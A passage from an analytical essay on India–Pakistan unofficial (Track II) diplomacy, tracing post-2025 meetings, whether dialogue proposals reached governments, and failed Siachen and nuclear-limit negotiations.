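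All three governments have reasons to prefer their own version. India has insisted for decades on dealing with Pakistan without outsiders. Pakistan welcomes foreign involvement, especially in Kashmir, and did not want to look like the side that gave in. Trump wanted credit for making peace.

The Indian and American accounts are largely compatible. India acknowledges that American officials called during the fighting, and the United States does not deny that the Indian and Pakistani officers spoke. American pressure could have persuaded Pakistan to call, or India to agree to a halt, even if no American joined the officers' conversation. It is unclear who first proposed a halt and how much the pressure mattered.

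India, Pakistan and the United States have not publicly credited retired officials with any part in the ceasefire. Pakistan's foreign minister said during the fighting that the two countries' national security advisers had been in touch. In each of the five crises, serving officials or foreign governments were passing messages at the most dangerous moments. Official contact lapsed for long periods afterwards, and there was more need for the unofficial meetings then.

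### The meetings since the fighting

People familiar with the meetings have described six between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly all of them anonymously.

| Date and place | Convener | Who attended | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, London | International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) | Politicians, experts and former diplomats; serving Pakistani military officers; no serving Indian officials | Not public; participants called the exchanges intense |
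| October 2025, Muscat | IISS | Serving and retired officials; names not public | Not public |
| December 2025, Thailand | The Chao Track, run by think tanks in New Delhi and Islamabad | Experts, academics, politicians and former senior officials | Not public |
| February 2026, Doha | A think tank based in Britain | A mix similar to Thailand's | Not public |
| June 2026, Colombo | IISS | Former officials, retired officers and politicians; one serving Pakistani diplomat | Terrorism, shared rivers, communication in crises, control of escalation |
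| June 2026, Bangkok | A Canadian university | Former intelligence officials and retired senior officers | Not public |

IISS already hosted gatherings of this kind regularly. For several years it has run a security conference in Bahrain and Oman with a centre at the US National Defense University. Hindustan Times reported that the conversations became more measured after the London gathering.

The published names of those who attended the Colombo meeting include one serving Pakistani diplomat and no serving Indian official. This list is still better evidence than the claim by Yousaf's unnamed sources that officials from both countries attended.

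Ram Madhav, a former general secretary of the BJP, objected to the story. Business Today's *'Nothing official, they speak for themselves'* quotes him as saying that the event was IISS's annual South Asia Dialogue, attended by scholars from several countries, and that he had spoken at one session and left. Hindustan Times reported that the Indians and Pakistanis also held a day and a half of separate discussions alongside that conference. Both accounts could be true if Madhav went only to the conference, so his presence at the smaller talks is doubtful, even though two newspapers listed him as a delegate.

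Yousaf called the Colombo meeting rare because serving officials took part, but it was not the first such contact since the war. Serving Pakistani officers had attended a meeting in London eleven months earlier. No serving Indians took part in either meeting. In April 2026, Hindustan Times's sources called the London meeting Track 1.5, but in June the newspaper's sources rejected that label for Colombo. Because the two meetings were alike in who attended from government, the change probably had more to do with publicity than with attendance.

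The evidence about Bangkok is thin. *Diplomazia all'ombra del sospetto*, an article on the Italian economics site Scenari Economici, reports that a Canadian university convened the meeting. That sounds like the Ottawa Dialogue, which has had a group for retired intelligence chiefs. But the article gives no names, and the site is unlikely to have first-hand knowledge of a secret meeting in Thailand.

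### What the governments could learn from them

The Pakistani foreign ministry official responsible for South Asia was at the Colombo meeting, so the ministry did not need to wait for a report. Pakistan has also kept sending some of the same people. Sherry Rehman, a former ambassador to Washington whose party belongs to the ruling alliance, and Isfandiyar Ali Khan Pataudi, a retired major general who served in Inter-Services Intelligence, have both attended many of the meetings since 2025. They can compare what Indians said in different months.

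According to Hindustan Times, India has sent a more varied group, including some sitting members of parliament and at least one member of the government's National Security Advisory Board. Vikram Misri, India's foreign secretary, said his government takes "no cognisance of these events". That may well be Indian policy, but someone in New Delhi has probably asked a former army chief what he heard.

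Messages probably reached both capitals, although nobody has published one. Yousaf cites Sri Lankan press reports that the delegates in Colombo looked for ways to get their ideas into official talks, which suggests they had no dependable way to do so. The two governments were also not holding regular official talks.

The meetings seem to have given Pakistan a fair idea of the mood in India. In May 2026 Dattatreya Hosabale, a senior leader of the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew, said that India "need not close the doors" to dialogue. Pakistani officials might have taken this as a sign that Modi was about to change course. But a retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds told Yousaf that although some Indian participants favoured dialogue, the general view was that Modi's government was not ready to move. Misri's dismissive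 remarks a few days later were consistent with this. Such information is a small but real benefit, because a government that expects an opening and does not get one may feel deceived.

Knowing the other side better can also make a government bolder. In BASIC's dialogues, Indian and Pakistani participants agreed that calling South Asia a nuclear flashpoint was too alarmist and that each country could rely on the other's restraint, though they also warned against complacency. Cervasio and colleagues concluded that leaders on both sides had become confident enough to use limited force. American and Soviet leaders, by contrast, had feared that any fighting would quickly turn nuclear.

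Thirteen months after BASIC published these findings, India and Pakistan fought on a larger scale than in 2019. The war stayed conventional and ended in four days, so the participants' confidence has proved justified so far. There is no sign that the dialogues gave the two governments that confidence, as they had already tested each other at Balakot. But if each side does learn the other's mood accurately from unofficial meetings, it also learns that the other will probably tolerate a limited attack. In this case, better understanding could make war more likely, although defenders of the dialogues tend to assume the opposite.

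Cervasio and colleagues propose a more specific role for unofficial dialogue. A standing Track II body would study how each side misread the other's signals in past crises and prepare ways to de-escalate the next one. They want an official hotline between the two leaders for urgent messages, because distrust limits what the army hotline can do. This division of work is sensible because retired officials have time to review what went wrong in 2019, while a prime minister who has to decide about missiles within hours needs to hear from someone who can give orders.

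### Closed doors in September

No further India–Pakistan meeting seems to have become public in the months after Bangkok, though organisers have kept most of these meetings quiet. The Pakistan Institute for Peace Studies, an independent think tank, invited two Indian peace activists, Om Parkash Shah and Sudheendra Kulkarni, to a security dialogue planned for 20 and 21 September 2026 in Islamabad, but the attempt to include them failed.

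*Two Indian activists were invited to scrapped security dialogue in Pakistan* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the institute's account. When official permission for the Indians did not arrive, the institute asked one of them to join by video. A man who identified himself as a defence ministry official then asked the institute to take Indian names off the programme, and it removed that invitee's name. The authorities still cancelled most foreign delegates' visas, the hotel cancelled the bookings, and the institute called off the event. The institute insisted that the Indians could not have been the reason, because by then none was taking part.

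Meanwhile, official contact had become slightly easier. About a week after the cancelled dialogue, India sent a senior diplomat, Alok Dimri, to Islamabad for a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body that includes both countries along with China and Russia. The Indian Express's *Indian official attends SCO event in Pakistan* (2026) described the trip as the first visit by an Indian official delegation since the war. India was obliged to attend as a member, but an Indian official also told the newspaper that "it is important for us to be in the room".

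In November Pakistan announced that its climate minister, Musadik Malik, would go to New Delhi for one of the organisation's cultural events. The Straits Times' *Pakistan says minister to make rare India visit for regional talks* reported that it would be the first trip to India by a Pakistani federal minister since May 2023. Arab News noted that neither country had announced bilateral talks for the visit. The organisation still gave both governments a reason to send people across the border without appearing to negotiate, which is much of Track II's purpose, according to its defenders. That autumn an Indian peace activist could not join a discussion in Islamabad even by video, although an Indian diplomat could go there on official business.

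## Did ideas and people pass from the dialogues to governments?

A government that decides it wants an agreement with a rival has little time to design one, so its officials will probably use a proposal that somebody has already worked through, ideally with people from the other side. Defenders of the India–Pakistan dialogues say participants have been building up a stock of such proposals, and of people who understand them, for the day when both leaders want an agreement. Shah criticized much about Neemrana but still saw unofficial diplomacy as slow and cumulative. Gowher Rizvi of the Ford Foundation, which helped fund Neemrana, told him that a small success in this work is a big one.

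Official work is slow as well. After the Lahore memorandum of 1999, the two governments took more than six years to turn its promise on missile tests into an agreement and eight years for the one on nuclear accidents. An idea that starts among retired officers meeting in Bangkok could reasonably take longer. But the argument's defenders set no deadline, so they can always reply that it is too early to judge. The argument is easier to test by tracing how far particular people and ideas got.

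### Kaye's three stages

Kaye divides the influence of Track II into three stages. In the first, socialization, participants learn the vocabulary of arms control and begin to think of security as something two enemies can improve together. In the second, filtering, they take the ideas to people outside the meeting, such as officials, members of parliament, journalists and students. In the third, policy adjustment, a government changes what it does, for example by signing an agreement or deploying its forces differently. Organisers can arrange the first stage but have little control over the third.

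Mahmud Ali Durrani, a Pakistani general who belonged to the Balusa Group, is a good example of socialization. He was at first a hard-liner on India, but he changed his mind and wrote a book about how the conflict was harming both countries. He became Pakistan's ambassador to the United States in 2006 and later its national security adviser, a post from which he was dismissed after the Mumbai attacks.

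How much of this was the group's doing is less clear. According to the group's own history, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Track II Indo-Pakistani Diplomacy* (2017), every member was already committed to better relations when the organisers chose them. If that is right, Durrani had begun to change his mind before he joined. He had other qualifications to be ambassador in Washington, where he had once been military attaché. His predecessor, the former army chief Jehangir Karamat, was a close friend.

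Durrani was still a serving officer, in charge of Pakistan's ordnance factories, when he joined with the army's informal approval. Strictly speaking, that made the early meetings Track 1.5. His ideas could therefore reach officials more directly than those of most Track II participants.

The Balusa Group also tried to spread its ideas by sending its reports to opinion makers in both countries and including senior newspaper editors, although the three it named were all Indians. Most Pakistani readers would have been hard to reach this way. Shah reported in 1997 that Pakistan's two leading Urdu dailies had a circulation five times the combined readership of five English-language papers. He also thought the Urdu press had much more influence on foreign policy than its Indian equivalents. Unofficial dialogues had almost completely ignored it until that year, when the US Information Service took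 editors from both countries on a travelling seminar.

The 2005 agreement to give notice of missile tests is the best South Asian candidate for a policy change influenced by the dialogues. Unofficial groups had discussed missiles for years before the governments signed it, but it is difficult to show that those discussions made a difference.

### Transfer, and how to measure it

Peter Jones, the convener of the Ottawa Dialogue, calls the passage of ideas from unofficial talks into government "transfer". In 2010 he told Rediff that a dialogue is effective if it develops ideas and transfers them, and that it has no control over what governments do next. He suggested that success could mean governments adopting some of the ideas, or the two sides talking and starting to think about further confidence-building measures and nuclear restraint. He has also told the University of Ottawa that organisers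 need to identify clear paths for transfer if dialogues are to be more than "just talking shops".

India and Pakistan met Jones's second measure in 2011, when they resumed regular talks, including nuclear ones. But the two prime ministers had agreed in April 2010 to resume the talks, two months before the Ottawa group adopted its first list of proposals in Copenhagen. The published proposals therefore came too late to influence the decision, though the group had already met twice and its members may have had some private influence on it.

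Some ideas are dropped before they reach a government. In the Rediff interview, Jones said that because both arsenals were growing, the two countries needed an agreement that their weapons "shouldn't go beyond a certain number". None of the five measures the group had just adopted set such a number, nor did any of the 25 it adopted the following year. Jones had deliberately recruited skeptics as well as supporters, which made the group's conclusions more credible but probably also made it impossible to agree on a warhead limit.

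The United States Institute of Peace uses "transfer" more broadly, to mean the spread of a dialogue's effects from its participants to any other group, practice or policy, so a retired general who changes minds at his old staff college has achieved transfer even if no minister hears of it. In 2015, when the institute commissioned a comparison of the dialogue projects it had funded, it noted that few such comparisons existed. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* explains part of the difficulty. Funders may want to know whether they got value for money, while facilitators may want to know whether a technique worked, and dialogues differ too much for a standard test. The article recommends assessing each dialogue repeatedly.

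Shah found the effect of the early India–Pakistan dialogues on policy hard to quantify. For *Beyond Boundaries* (1997), Navnita Chadha Behera, Paul Evans and Gowher Rizvi interviewed about 250 people who had taken part in South Asian dialogues. According to Wadlow's 2003 review of the study, also titled *Beyond Boundaries*, those involved generally considered the dialogues useful, but the hardest problem the study identified was getting ideas from them into government decision-making.

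The participants' approval is not surprising, since people who go to such meetings are likely to think well of them and membership carried prestige. They may also judge their own influence poorly, because an official who borrows an idea need not tell the person who suggested it.

### Members who took office

Shirin Tahir-Kheli, who convened the Balusa Group, asked both prime ministers for their support before she began. She wanted the group to survive changes of government, so she invited politicians from rival parties. The four that the Foreign Policy Research Institute names all went on to high office:

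- Jaswant Singh of the BJP became India's foreign minister in 1998.
- Mani Shankar Aiyar of the Congress party became India's petroleum minister in 2004.
- Shah Mahmood Qureshi, then of the Pakistan People's Party, became Pakistan's foreign minister in 2008.
- Shahid Khaqan Abbasi of the Muslim League became Pakistan's prime minister in 2017.

The group had picked prominent politicians who had a good chance of holding office whether or not they took part. In government they mostly did what their positions required. After the nuclear tests of May 1998, Singh was one of India's main defenders abroad, and he published the article "Against Nuclear Apartheid" that year. Qureshi's talks with his Indian counterpart in July 2010 ended in a public quarrel. Abbasi was prime minister in April 2018, when Pakistan let the Indian delegates in for the revived Neemrana dialogue. He had been to such meetings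 himself and may have been more willing to allow one as a result, though there is no public evidence that he made the decision.

Far more people have moved from government into the dialogues than from the dialogues into government. Tariq Osman Hyder, for example, negotiated on nuclear questions for Pakistan before he took part in the Ottawa Dialogue. This makes ideas harder to trace, because when an unofficial paper resembles an official text, a former official may have brought the idea from government.

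The organisers of the summer school for young Indians and Pakistanis relied more on people than on particular proposals. Stephen Cohen, an American scholar of South Asia, expected a "third generation" that bore no responsibility for the region's past to come to power "sooner rather than later". Shah was hopeful too, but he worried that textbooks, parents and careers in the army or civil service would pass on the old hostility. He also cited John Thompson, director of a Canadian think tank, who argued that a third generation may try to settle the first generation's scores.

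Someone who attended the school at thirty in 1997 would now be nearly sixty, a common age for running a ministry in South Asia. Yet the governments have signed no new nuclear measure since 2007, even as that generation's careers advanced. The school's graduates may have been the wrong people to carry its ideas into government. According to Shah, the school helped many students get fellowships and start careers in security studies. George Perkovich, one of its founders, told him that South Asia lacked institutions to support independent views on security, which made it hard to form a community of analysts.

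### Tracing five ideas

A co-founder of the Stimson Center credited its dialogues with the agreement between India and Pakistan to give notice of military exercises. The two countries signed that agreement in April 1991, the year Stimson's programme began, so the dialogues may not have come first. The Brasstacks exercise had also frightened both countries four years earlier, so they already understood the danger. Stimson may have made a smaller contribution later by teaching people how such measures work.

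| Idea | Unofficial work on it | What governments did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of military exercises | Stimson programme from 1991 | Signed an agreement in April 1991 | Still in force |
| Notice of ballistic missile tests | Discussions of missiles from the mid-1990s | Promised it at Lahore in 1999, signed an agreement in 2005 | In force, with gaps in compliance |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | Stimson, 2003; CSIS, 2003–04; Ottawa, 2010 and 2011 | Agreed on a foreign secretaries' hotline in 2004, but no centres | Never set up |
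| Bus across the Line of Control | Origin unclear | India proposed it in 2003 and Pakistan agreed in 2005 | Ran from 2005 to 2019 |
| Iran–Pakistan–India gas pipeline | Proposed in 1989; Balusa Group from 1995 | Negotiated in the mid-2000s | India dropped out; no gas has reached it |

The dates suggest that the idea of giving notice of missile tests could have passed from the Shanghai Process to governments. The Process was working on missile proposals from 1994, five years before the Lahore memorandum. But the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of missile launches, and any foreign ministry could have copied their text. The preamble to the 2005 notification agreement refers to the Lahore memorandum and doesn't credit any unofficial group, though diplomatic texts normally wouldn't.

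Cheema (2006), then president of a research institute in Islamabad, credits the dialogues in general terms in *The Contribution of Track II towards India-Pakistan Relations*. He writes that they increased understanding, aired feasible alternatives and led to suggestions for confidence-building measures, and he calls the back channel "very useful". If Track II contributed to the missile agreement, it most likely did so by making a Cold War idea familiar to people in both capitals. That would count as transfer, but only a participant in the official talks could confirm it.

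In 2003 and 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held workshops on nuclear risk reduction centres. Its report is said to have reached Pervez Musharraf's desk within five days. As both president and army chief, he was probably the most influential recipient it could have had. Stimson's 2003 workshop had also recommended such centres, and the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up their own in 1987, so the idea did not originate with CSIS.

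In June 2004 Indian and Pakistani officials agreed on a hotline between their foreign secretaries, which would do some of the centres' work without new offices or permanent staff. Disarming Conflict reported that the Ottawa group was still calling for the "early creation" of the centres in July 2011, but the governments never set them up. Even if the report persuaded Musharraf, India would also have had to agree, and getting a paper to him quickly could not secure that agreement.

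In October 2003 India's foreign minister proposed a bus between Srinagar, on the Indian side of Kashmir, and Muzaffarabad, on the Pakistani side. The governments agreed on it in February 2005, and it started running that April. Cheema lists it among the positive developments of the time. Participants in unofficial dialogues had been discussing travel across the Line of Control for years, but it is hard to say who first thought of running a bus on the old road, since Kashmiris with relatives on the other side could have suggested it themselves.

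The two governments struggled to agree on what papers passengers would carry. India wanted passports, but Pakistan objected that using them would treat the Line of Control as an international border. Officials settled on special permits. If an unofficial group proposed the permits, it would have a strong claim to credit, but no official seems to have said publicly that one did. The service stopped in 2019 as relations collapsed.

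Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy researcher, and Ali Shams Ardekani, an Iranian official, proposed a pipeline from Iran through Pakistan to India in 1989. The Balusa Group took up the idea in 1995 and studied how India and Pakistan could both benefit. One of the group's two American members, Toufiq Siddiqi, was an energy specialist. The Foreign Policy Research Institute lists joint work on the pipeline among the group's achievements.

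Aiyar, a former member, then took the idea into government. As petroleum minister, he went to Islamabad in 2005 to negotiate over the pipeline. This is a rare case in which both a person and an idea can be traced from an unofficial dialogue into official talks. But Aiyar had been India's consul general in Karachi long before he joined the group, and he might have supported the pipeline without it. He lost the petroleum ministry in January 2006. India withdrew from the project a few years later amid disputes over price and security and strong American opposition to any deal with Iran.

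The Balusa Group also claims to have carried messages. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, India and Pakistan exchanged messages through the group during the Kargil war. The institute's summary does not specify who sent them, what they contained or whether anyone acted on them. The claim is plausible, since Jaswant Singh was India's foreign minister by then. But the messages that clearly affected the fighting went through other channels, above all between Clinton and Sharif.

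The best documented example of an idea passing from the dialogues to governments is therefore a pipeline that never reached India, and neither the pipeline nor the bus would have limited weapons. On nuclear matters, the governments agreed to notify each other of missile tests, which required little of them, but did not set up the risk reduction centres. There is no public evidence that either government seriously considered an unofficial proposal to limit its weapons.

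### What stood in the way

Participants often reported to their governments, which had no obligation to reply. Balusa's members gave long briefings to senior people at home. Neither country had a procedure requiring officials to assess a proposal and give reasons for rejecting it. Shah found that official and unofficial diplomats rarely interacted. An idea's progress therefore depended on whether someone like Durrani happened to know the right person, and it could stop when that person changed jobs.

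In December 2024, India's foreign ministry told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that it supports Track 1.5 and Track II meetings held by think tanks and universities. The statement was not specifically about Pakistan. Less than two years later, India's foreign secretary insisted that the government took no notice of unofficial meetings with Pakistanis.

Many officials thought little of the participants. In the 1997 study that Wadlow reviews, some policymakers dismissed outsiders as "naive meddlers and amateurs" who lacked the skills or information to handle sensitive subjects. One official spoke of "well-intentioned people wasting their time and ours". Many saw no use for unofficial talks even for testing ideas, especially on Kashmir, confidence-building measures and nuclear weapons. The Ford Foundation, which also paid for dialogues, partly funded the study, so the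 researchers had little reason to exaggerate the contempt.

The word "amateurs" is odd for former foreign secretaries and generals, but officials had other reasons to distrust them. Critics told Shah that some retired officials had defended hard-line policies throughout their careers and had a "change of religion" in favour of peace after they retired. A serving diplomat could reasonably ask why they had not acted when they had the power. According to Shah, some serving officials also guarded their control over relations with the other country and would have resented any outsider.

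The ten to twenty people who decide such matters seldom attended the meetings. Sundeep Waslekar, an Indian analyst whom Shah quotes, complained in 1995 that the dialogues involved few people "who can directly influence policies". One exception was a conflict-resolution workshop in the Maldives that May, which Waslekar's organisation in Bombay helped hold. Ten of the thirty South Asian politicians who attended were current or former ministers. But ministers do not necessarily control nuclear policy, least of all in Pakistan.

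Inviting decision-makers would create another problem, because they would bring their instructions. Even retired participants tend to repeat their government's line. Radha Kumar complained to ETV Bharat in April 2026 that "people become nationalists and ultimately, you are addressing the governments". Samina Yasmeen and Aabha Dixit, two scholars whom Shah cites, noticed the same thing in 1995 and called it "anticipatory compliance". Participants reject a proposal because they expect their government to reject it, so the government never has to consider it.

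Organisers have tried inviting people with different views. Some of the people Behera and her colleagues interviewed thought that debates among doves would persuade nobody and that skeptics needed to take part. Others, especially activists, thought the dialogues were too fragile for that and preferred to build networks first. Wadlow describes a related disagreement about the purpose of the dialogues. Some think they can make only a marginal difference until governments decide to improve relations. Others think governments are too weak to move first, so people outside them must build public support for change.

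The Ottawa group overcame several of these obstacles with its 2011 statement. Its Pakistani members departed from their army's policy on short-range nuclear weapons, and nobody could seriously call the members amateurs. They published the proposals before official nuclear talks, and someone in each ministry must have read them. Better reporting or a bolder group would therefore probably not have changed the result. Anil Trigunayat, the former Indian ambassador, told ETV Bharat in 2026 that he doubted the current meetings could bring significant advances, because Modi's government regarded its refusal to talk while terrorism continued as a red line.

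## Did the politics rule out agreement whatever the dialogues did?

Two governments will agree to limit their weapons only if each prefers the limit to having none. India and Pakistan may never have been in that position. If so, they would still not have reached an agreement even if the retired officials in the dialogues had written better proposals and got them to the right ministers.

### Why limits looked like a bad bargain

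If each country gave up half its nuclear warheads, Pakistan would lose half the weapons it counts on to stop India's army, which would still be much larger than its own. An equal cut would therefore weaken Pakistan more than India. As in 1998, Pakistan would want India to reduce its conventional forces in return, and India would refuse.

Retired officers and diplomats ran into this problem in Bangkok in February 2012, at a meeting that the University of Ottawa organised with the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Maleeha Lodhi, a former Pakistani ambassador who attended, wrote in an account republished by the Atlantic Council that the growing gap in conventional forces led to more discussion than agreement. India was modernising its forces, moving more of them forward and developing missile defences. One speaker said Pakistan's response would add to "high-risk postures". On this subject,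 the group could propose only that the two militaries meet to discuss their doctrines.

China makes it harder for India and Pakistan to agree on a warhead cap. Suppose India wanted room for 400 warheads, to narrow the gap with China's estimated 620. A cap of 400 each would not restrain Pakistan, which has about 170, and Pakistan would be very unlikely to accept a lower cap than India's. A cap of 200 each might suit Pakistan, but it would hold India to about a third of what China already has. China could in principle join the talks, but it builds its forces with the United States in mind and would probably want limits on American forces too.

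India and Pakistan have each made the other's hardest concession a condition for progress. In many negotiations, adding subjects instead makes agreement easier, because a government can give way on one and gain on another. In Bangkok the Indians called terrorism the main problem between the two countries, while the Pakistanis said it was the unresolved disputes. The American journalist Steve Coll writes in *The Back Channel* (*The New Yorker*, 2009) that Pakistan's generals have sponsored militants as a cheap way to keep India off balance. Pakistan would lose a means of pressing India over Kashmir if it gave up the militants first, and India would seem to be rewarding attacks if it negotiated over Kashmir first.

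Pakistan's army could block an agreement even if both countries' leaders liked the terms. In a lecture, *The Perils of Peace*, Coll (2010) explained that many Pakistani civilians believe the army needs the threat from India to justify its budget and its role in politics. In November 2008 Asif Ali Zardari, Pakistan's new civilian president, told a conference in New Delhi by video that his country might adopt a policy of no first use of nuclear weapons. The policy would have overturned the army's doctrine, and Pakistan never adopted it. Gunmen attacked Mumbai later the same month. Some Indian officials and analysts saw the attack as a warning to Zardari from Pakistan's military intelligence service, although American officials told Coll they had no evidence that serving officers had taken part.

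Militants who oppose a settlement can also make it politically harder for leaders to negotiate. A handful of gunmen can carry out an attack that lets a leader's opponents say talking has achieved nothing. Coll pointed out that a bold peace with India would also help insurgents in Pakistan recruit, because they already accused the government of betraying Islam.

### Siachen: an agreement with a known solution

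Agreement on the Siachen glacier should have been much easier to reach than agreement on nuclear weapons. Nobody lives on the glacier, and both armies have lost many men there to the cold and to avalanches. India had lost 814 soldiers by 2012, according to retired Indian Vice Admiral A. K. Singh, writing for the Atlantic Council. That year an avalanche killed 139 people on the Pakistani side.

The Siachen dispute exists because the line the two countries drew through Kashmir in 1972 stops at map point NJ9842, short of the glacier. India holds that the line runs north from there to the Chinese border, while Pakistani maps show it running to the Karakoram Pass, further east. J. N. Dixit, India's foreign secretary in 1992, put the difference in territory at about 3,500 square miles (Diwanji, in *Political instability, Pak insincerity held up Siachen agreement, reveals Dixit*). India sent troops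 to the glacier in April 1984 and has held the high ground on the Saltoro ridge, west of the glacier, ever since.

In June 1989 the two defence secretaries agreed to work towards a settlement on Siachen based on moving their forces back. An Indian minister gave the wording to the Parliament of India (1989) a month later, and said the governments had not signed an agreement. The joint statement left the two armies to decide where the troops would go. A. G. Noorani, an Indian lawyer who favoured a settlement, recounts in Dawn's *Siachen* (2013) that India's army chiefs then insisted on identifying the positions the troops already held, and that Pakistan refused.

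India wanted both armies to mark their positions on maps and sign them before anyone withdrew, a demand that became known as authentication. If Pakistani troops later turned up on the ridge, the maps would prove they had broken the agreement. According to the Centre for Policy Research, an Indian think tank, India's army feared that Pakistan would send soldiers disguised as militants, as it had at Kargil. But a signed map could also help India when the two governments came to draw the missing part of the line, because it would record Pakistan's acceptance that Indian troops had been there.

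The defence secretaries came closer to agreement in November 1992. The Hindu's *Text of draft Indian and Pakistani proposals on Siachen, November 1992* gives both sides' proposals. Pakistan first proposed that both armies leave a triangle with one corner at the Karakoram Pass. India could not accept this because the triangle followed Pakistan's claim. Pakistan then offered a different clause, under which an annex would list the positions each army was to vacate, but those positions would give neither country a legal claim or "a political or moral right" to the area. This would give India its record of the positions without letting India use it to support a claim.

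N. N. Vohra, who led the Indian team, later said that the two sides had finished the text by about ten in the evening and were due to sign it at ten the next morning, but that night he received instructions not to sign. Noorani thinks the prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, wanted to appease the opposition BJP. Dixit blamed the uproar after Hindu nationalists demolished a mosque at Ayodhya, but that happened on 6 December, a month after Vohra received his instructions, so it can only explain why Rao did not return to the text. Another Indian account, *Can't lower our guard against Pakistan*, says Rao had approved negotiations but had told his officials not to conclude an agreement, which would also explain the late instructions. In all these accounts, the negotiators had agreed on a text and the prime minister stopped them from signing it.

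A third attempt, in 2006, is an even better test of whether authentication was the real obstacle. Shyam Saran, then India's foreign secretary, wrote in a memoir that both armies had agreed to sign maps marking their positions. By his account, as reported in The Hindu's *India, Pakistan nearly agreed on Siachen three times* (2017), the draft went to India's cabinet committee on security in May, just before the defence secretaries were to meet. M. K. Narayanan, the national security adviser, attacked it, arguing that India could not trust Pakistan, that the public would object, and that withdrawing would weaken India against both Pakistan and China. The army chief, General J. J. Singh, had gone along with earlier drafts but now sided with Narayanan, and the plan failed.

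Saran wanted the agreement, so he may have made its opponents look worse than they were. But General Singh attended the book's launch and, according to the report, did not deny the story. He asked whether India could have trusted Pakistani troops not to return. The episode also shows that India's army, like Pakistan's, has a veto. India's generals answer to elected ministers, but ministers seldom want to overrule them on whether a position is safe to give up.

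### The retired officers' plan of 2012

The Ottawa and Atlantic Council project took up Siachen after these failures. Atlantic Council's *India-Pakistan Military CBMs project* (2012) lists the project's main meetings, in Dubai in November 2011, Bangkok in February 2012 and Lahore that September. Jehangir Karamat, a former Pakistani army chief, and Shashi Tyagi, a former Indian air force chief, chaired the two teams. The teams were still arguing over authentication in Bangkok. According to A. K. Singh, a member of the Indian team, the Pakistanis worried that India would get the signed record and then stop negotiating.

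The participants dealt with this by making every step part of one package. The Atlantic Council's *Siachen Proposal* (2012) gives the text they agreed on in Lahore. The armies would jointly record their positions, but the same agreement would already commit both to withdraw. Most of the other elements had appeared in the official drafts of 1992.

| Question | India's draft, 1992 | Pakistan's drafts, 1992 | Retired officers' proposal, 2012 |
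|---|---|---|---|
| Which positions to leave | Named positions on each side | Everything inside the triangle; later, areas shown in an annex | Both armies record their positions and exchange the records |
| The line beyond NJ9842 | The governments settle it by a deadline | A joint commission reports within six months of the withdrawal; later, part of a wider settlement | A joint commission settles it |
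| If one side returns | The other may use any means, including force | Neither may change the area's status | The other keeps "the option of punitive action" |
| Monitoring | Details left blank | Military experts supply an annex | Joint flights, inspections and a watch on supply routes |

The monitoring plan was the retired officers' main contribution. Withdrawal would take place between May and September, when the weather allows. It would start with medium artillery and end with the base camps, which scientists might later use. An Indian and a Pakistani helicopter would meet and fly along the front together to photograph the abandoned posts. Each side could ask to land and inspect a site. Each would also agree not to interfere with the other's surveillance, such as by satellite.

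The participants relied on geography to catch a secret return. An army cannot hold a post at those heights without supplies, and a quick reoccupation would need aircraft that the other side could easily see. Monitors could therefore watch the supply routes instead of every ridge. The plan acknowledged that India's return would be easier to spot than Pakistan's, because all Indian supplies go through one place, Dzingrulma, while Pakistan has several routes through civilian villages.

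The plan did much to solve the problem of detection, but India's army was more worried about what it could do if it detected a violation. According to a hostile article in Indian Defence Review, a former army chief had told the government in writing that India could not retake the ridge if Pakistan occupied it. If he was right, neither photographs of Pakistani troops on the heights nor the right to punish Pakistan would restore India's position. Pakistan held lower ground, so it had much less to lose from a mutual withdrawal. Nuclear weapons posed the same bargaining problem with the countries reversed, since Pakistan had more to lose there from equal steps.

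Singh thought the proposals were workable. He wrote that the group had found a way to withdraw from Siachen, but that only the government could say why and when India should do so. He openly doubted the reasons for withdrawing, since in his view India held the better ground, could now keep troops there indefinitely, and was preventing Pakistani and Chinese forces from linking up. He also asked why India should not tie Siachen to terrorism.

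India's government had made its position on Siachen clear before the group of retired officers finished its plan. Ahead of official talks in June 2012, the army chief, V. K. Singh, dismissed Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's proposal to turn Siachen into a "peace mountain" and ruled out withdrawal, according to Clarion India's *So Who Foiled an India-Pakistan Deal on Siachen?*. *The Siachen Impasse* (Raghavan, 2012) notes that the talks, the thirteenth round since the 1980s, ended on 12 June without agreement. The retired officers adopted their plan three months later. Killings on the Line of Control then stopped the official dialogue in January 2013, so officials had no meeting at which to consider the plan.

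The Indian public also received the plan badly. Indian Defence Review reports that when two members of the team defended it at a meeting in New Delhi, the audience, including a former army chief, turned on them. The article claims that the government had secretly asked the team to work out a withdrawal, though it concedes that most members denied this. The article is too partisan to settle the matter. If the claim were true, the government would have ordered the plan, received it in finished form and still not used it.

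### When leaders did want a settlement

If the political obstacles were impossible to overcome, leaders who wanted an agreement should have made no progress. Leaders have tried to reach one at least three times since 1998, each time through secret envoys or intelligence officers.

#### Mishra and Naik, 1999

After the Lahore summit of February 1999, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif each chose someone to discuss Kashmir in private. Vajpayee picked R. K. Mishra, who chaired the editorial board of a Mumbai newspaper group. Sharif's first choice, his principal secretary, died. According to Rediff, Sharif then chose Niaz Naik, the Neemrana member who also carried messages for him that summer.

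The envoys met at a Delhi hotel in late March. One idea was to divide Jammu and Kashmir along the Chenab river, roughly between its Hindu and Muslim areas, according to a biography of Vajpayee described in ThePrint's *Book reveals secret talks and 'Chenab Formula' for J&K before Kargil war*. Naik later said that without the fighting at Kargil the two countries would have reached an agreement by September or October. A former Pakistani foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmed Khan, has said there was a draft.

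These claims are probably too optimistic. A border on the Chenab would have meant giving Pakistan the Kashmir Valley, which no Indian prime minister could easily have defended. Sharif told Coll that the envoys had agreed on nothing in the early days, though he thought they were making good progress. They had only a few weeks before Kargil. Coll believes General Pervez Musharraf, then army chief, wanted to break up the peace talks. According to Outlook India's *LoC As Border*, the army did not know about the envoys' secret talks. If so, Musharraf may have been reacting to the public summit, which he resented, but his operation still ended the envoys' work.

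#### Lambah and Aziz, 2004–07

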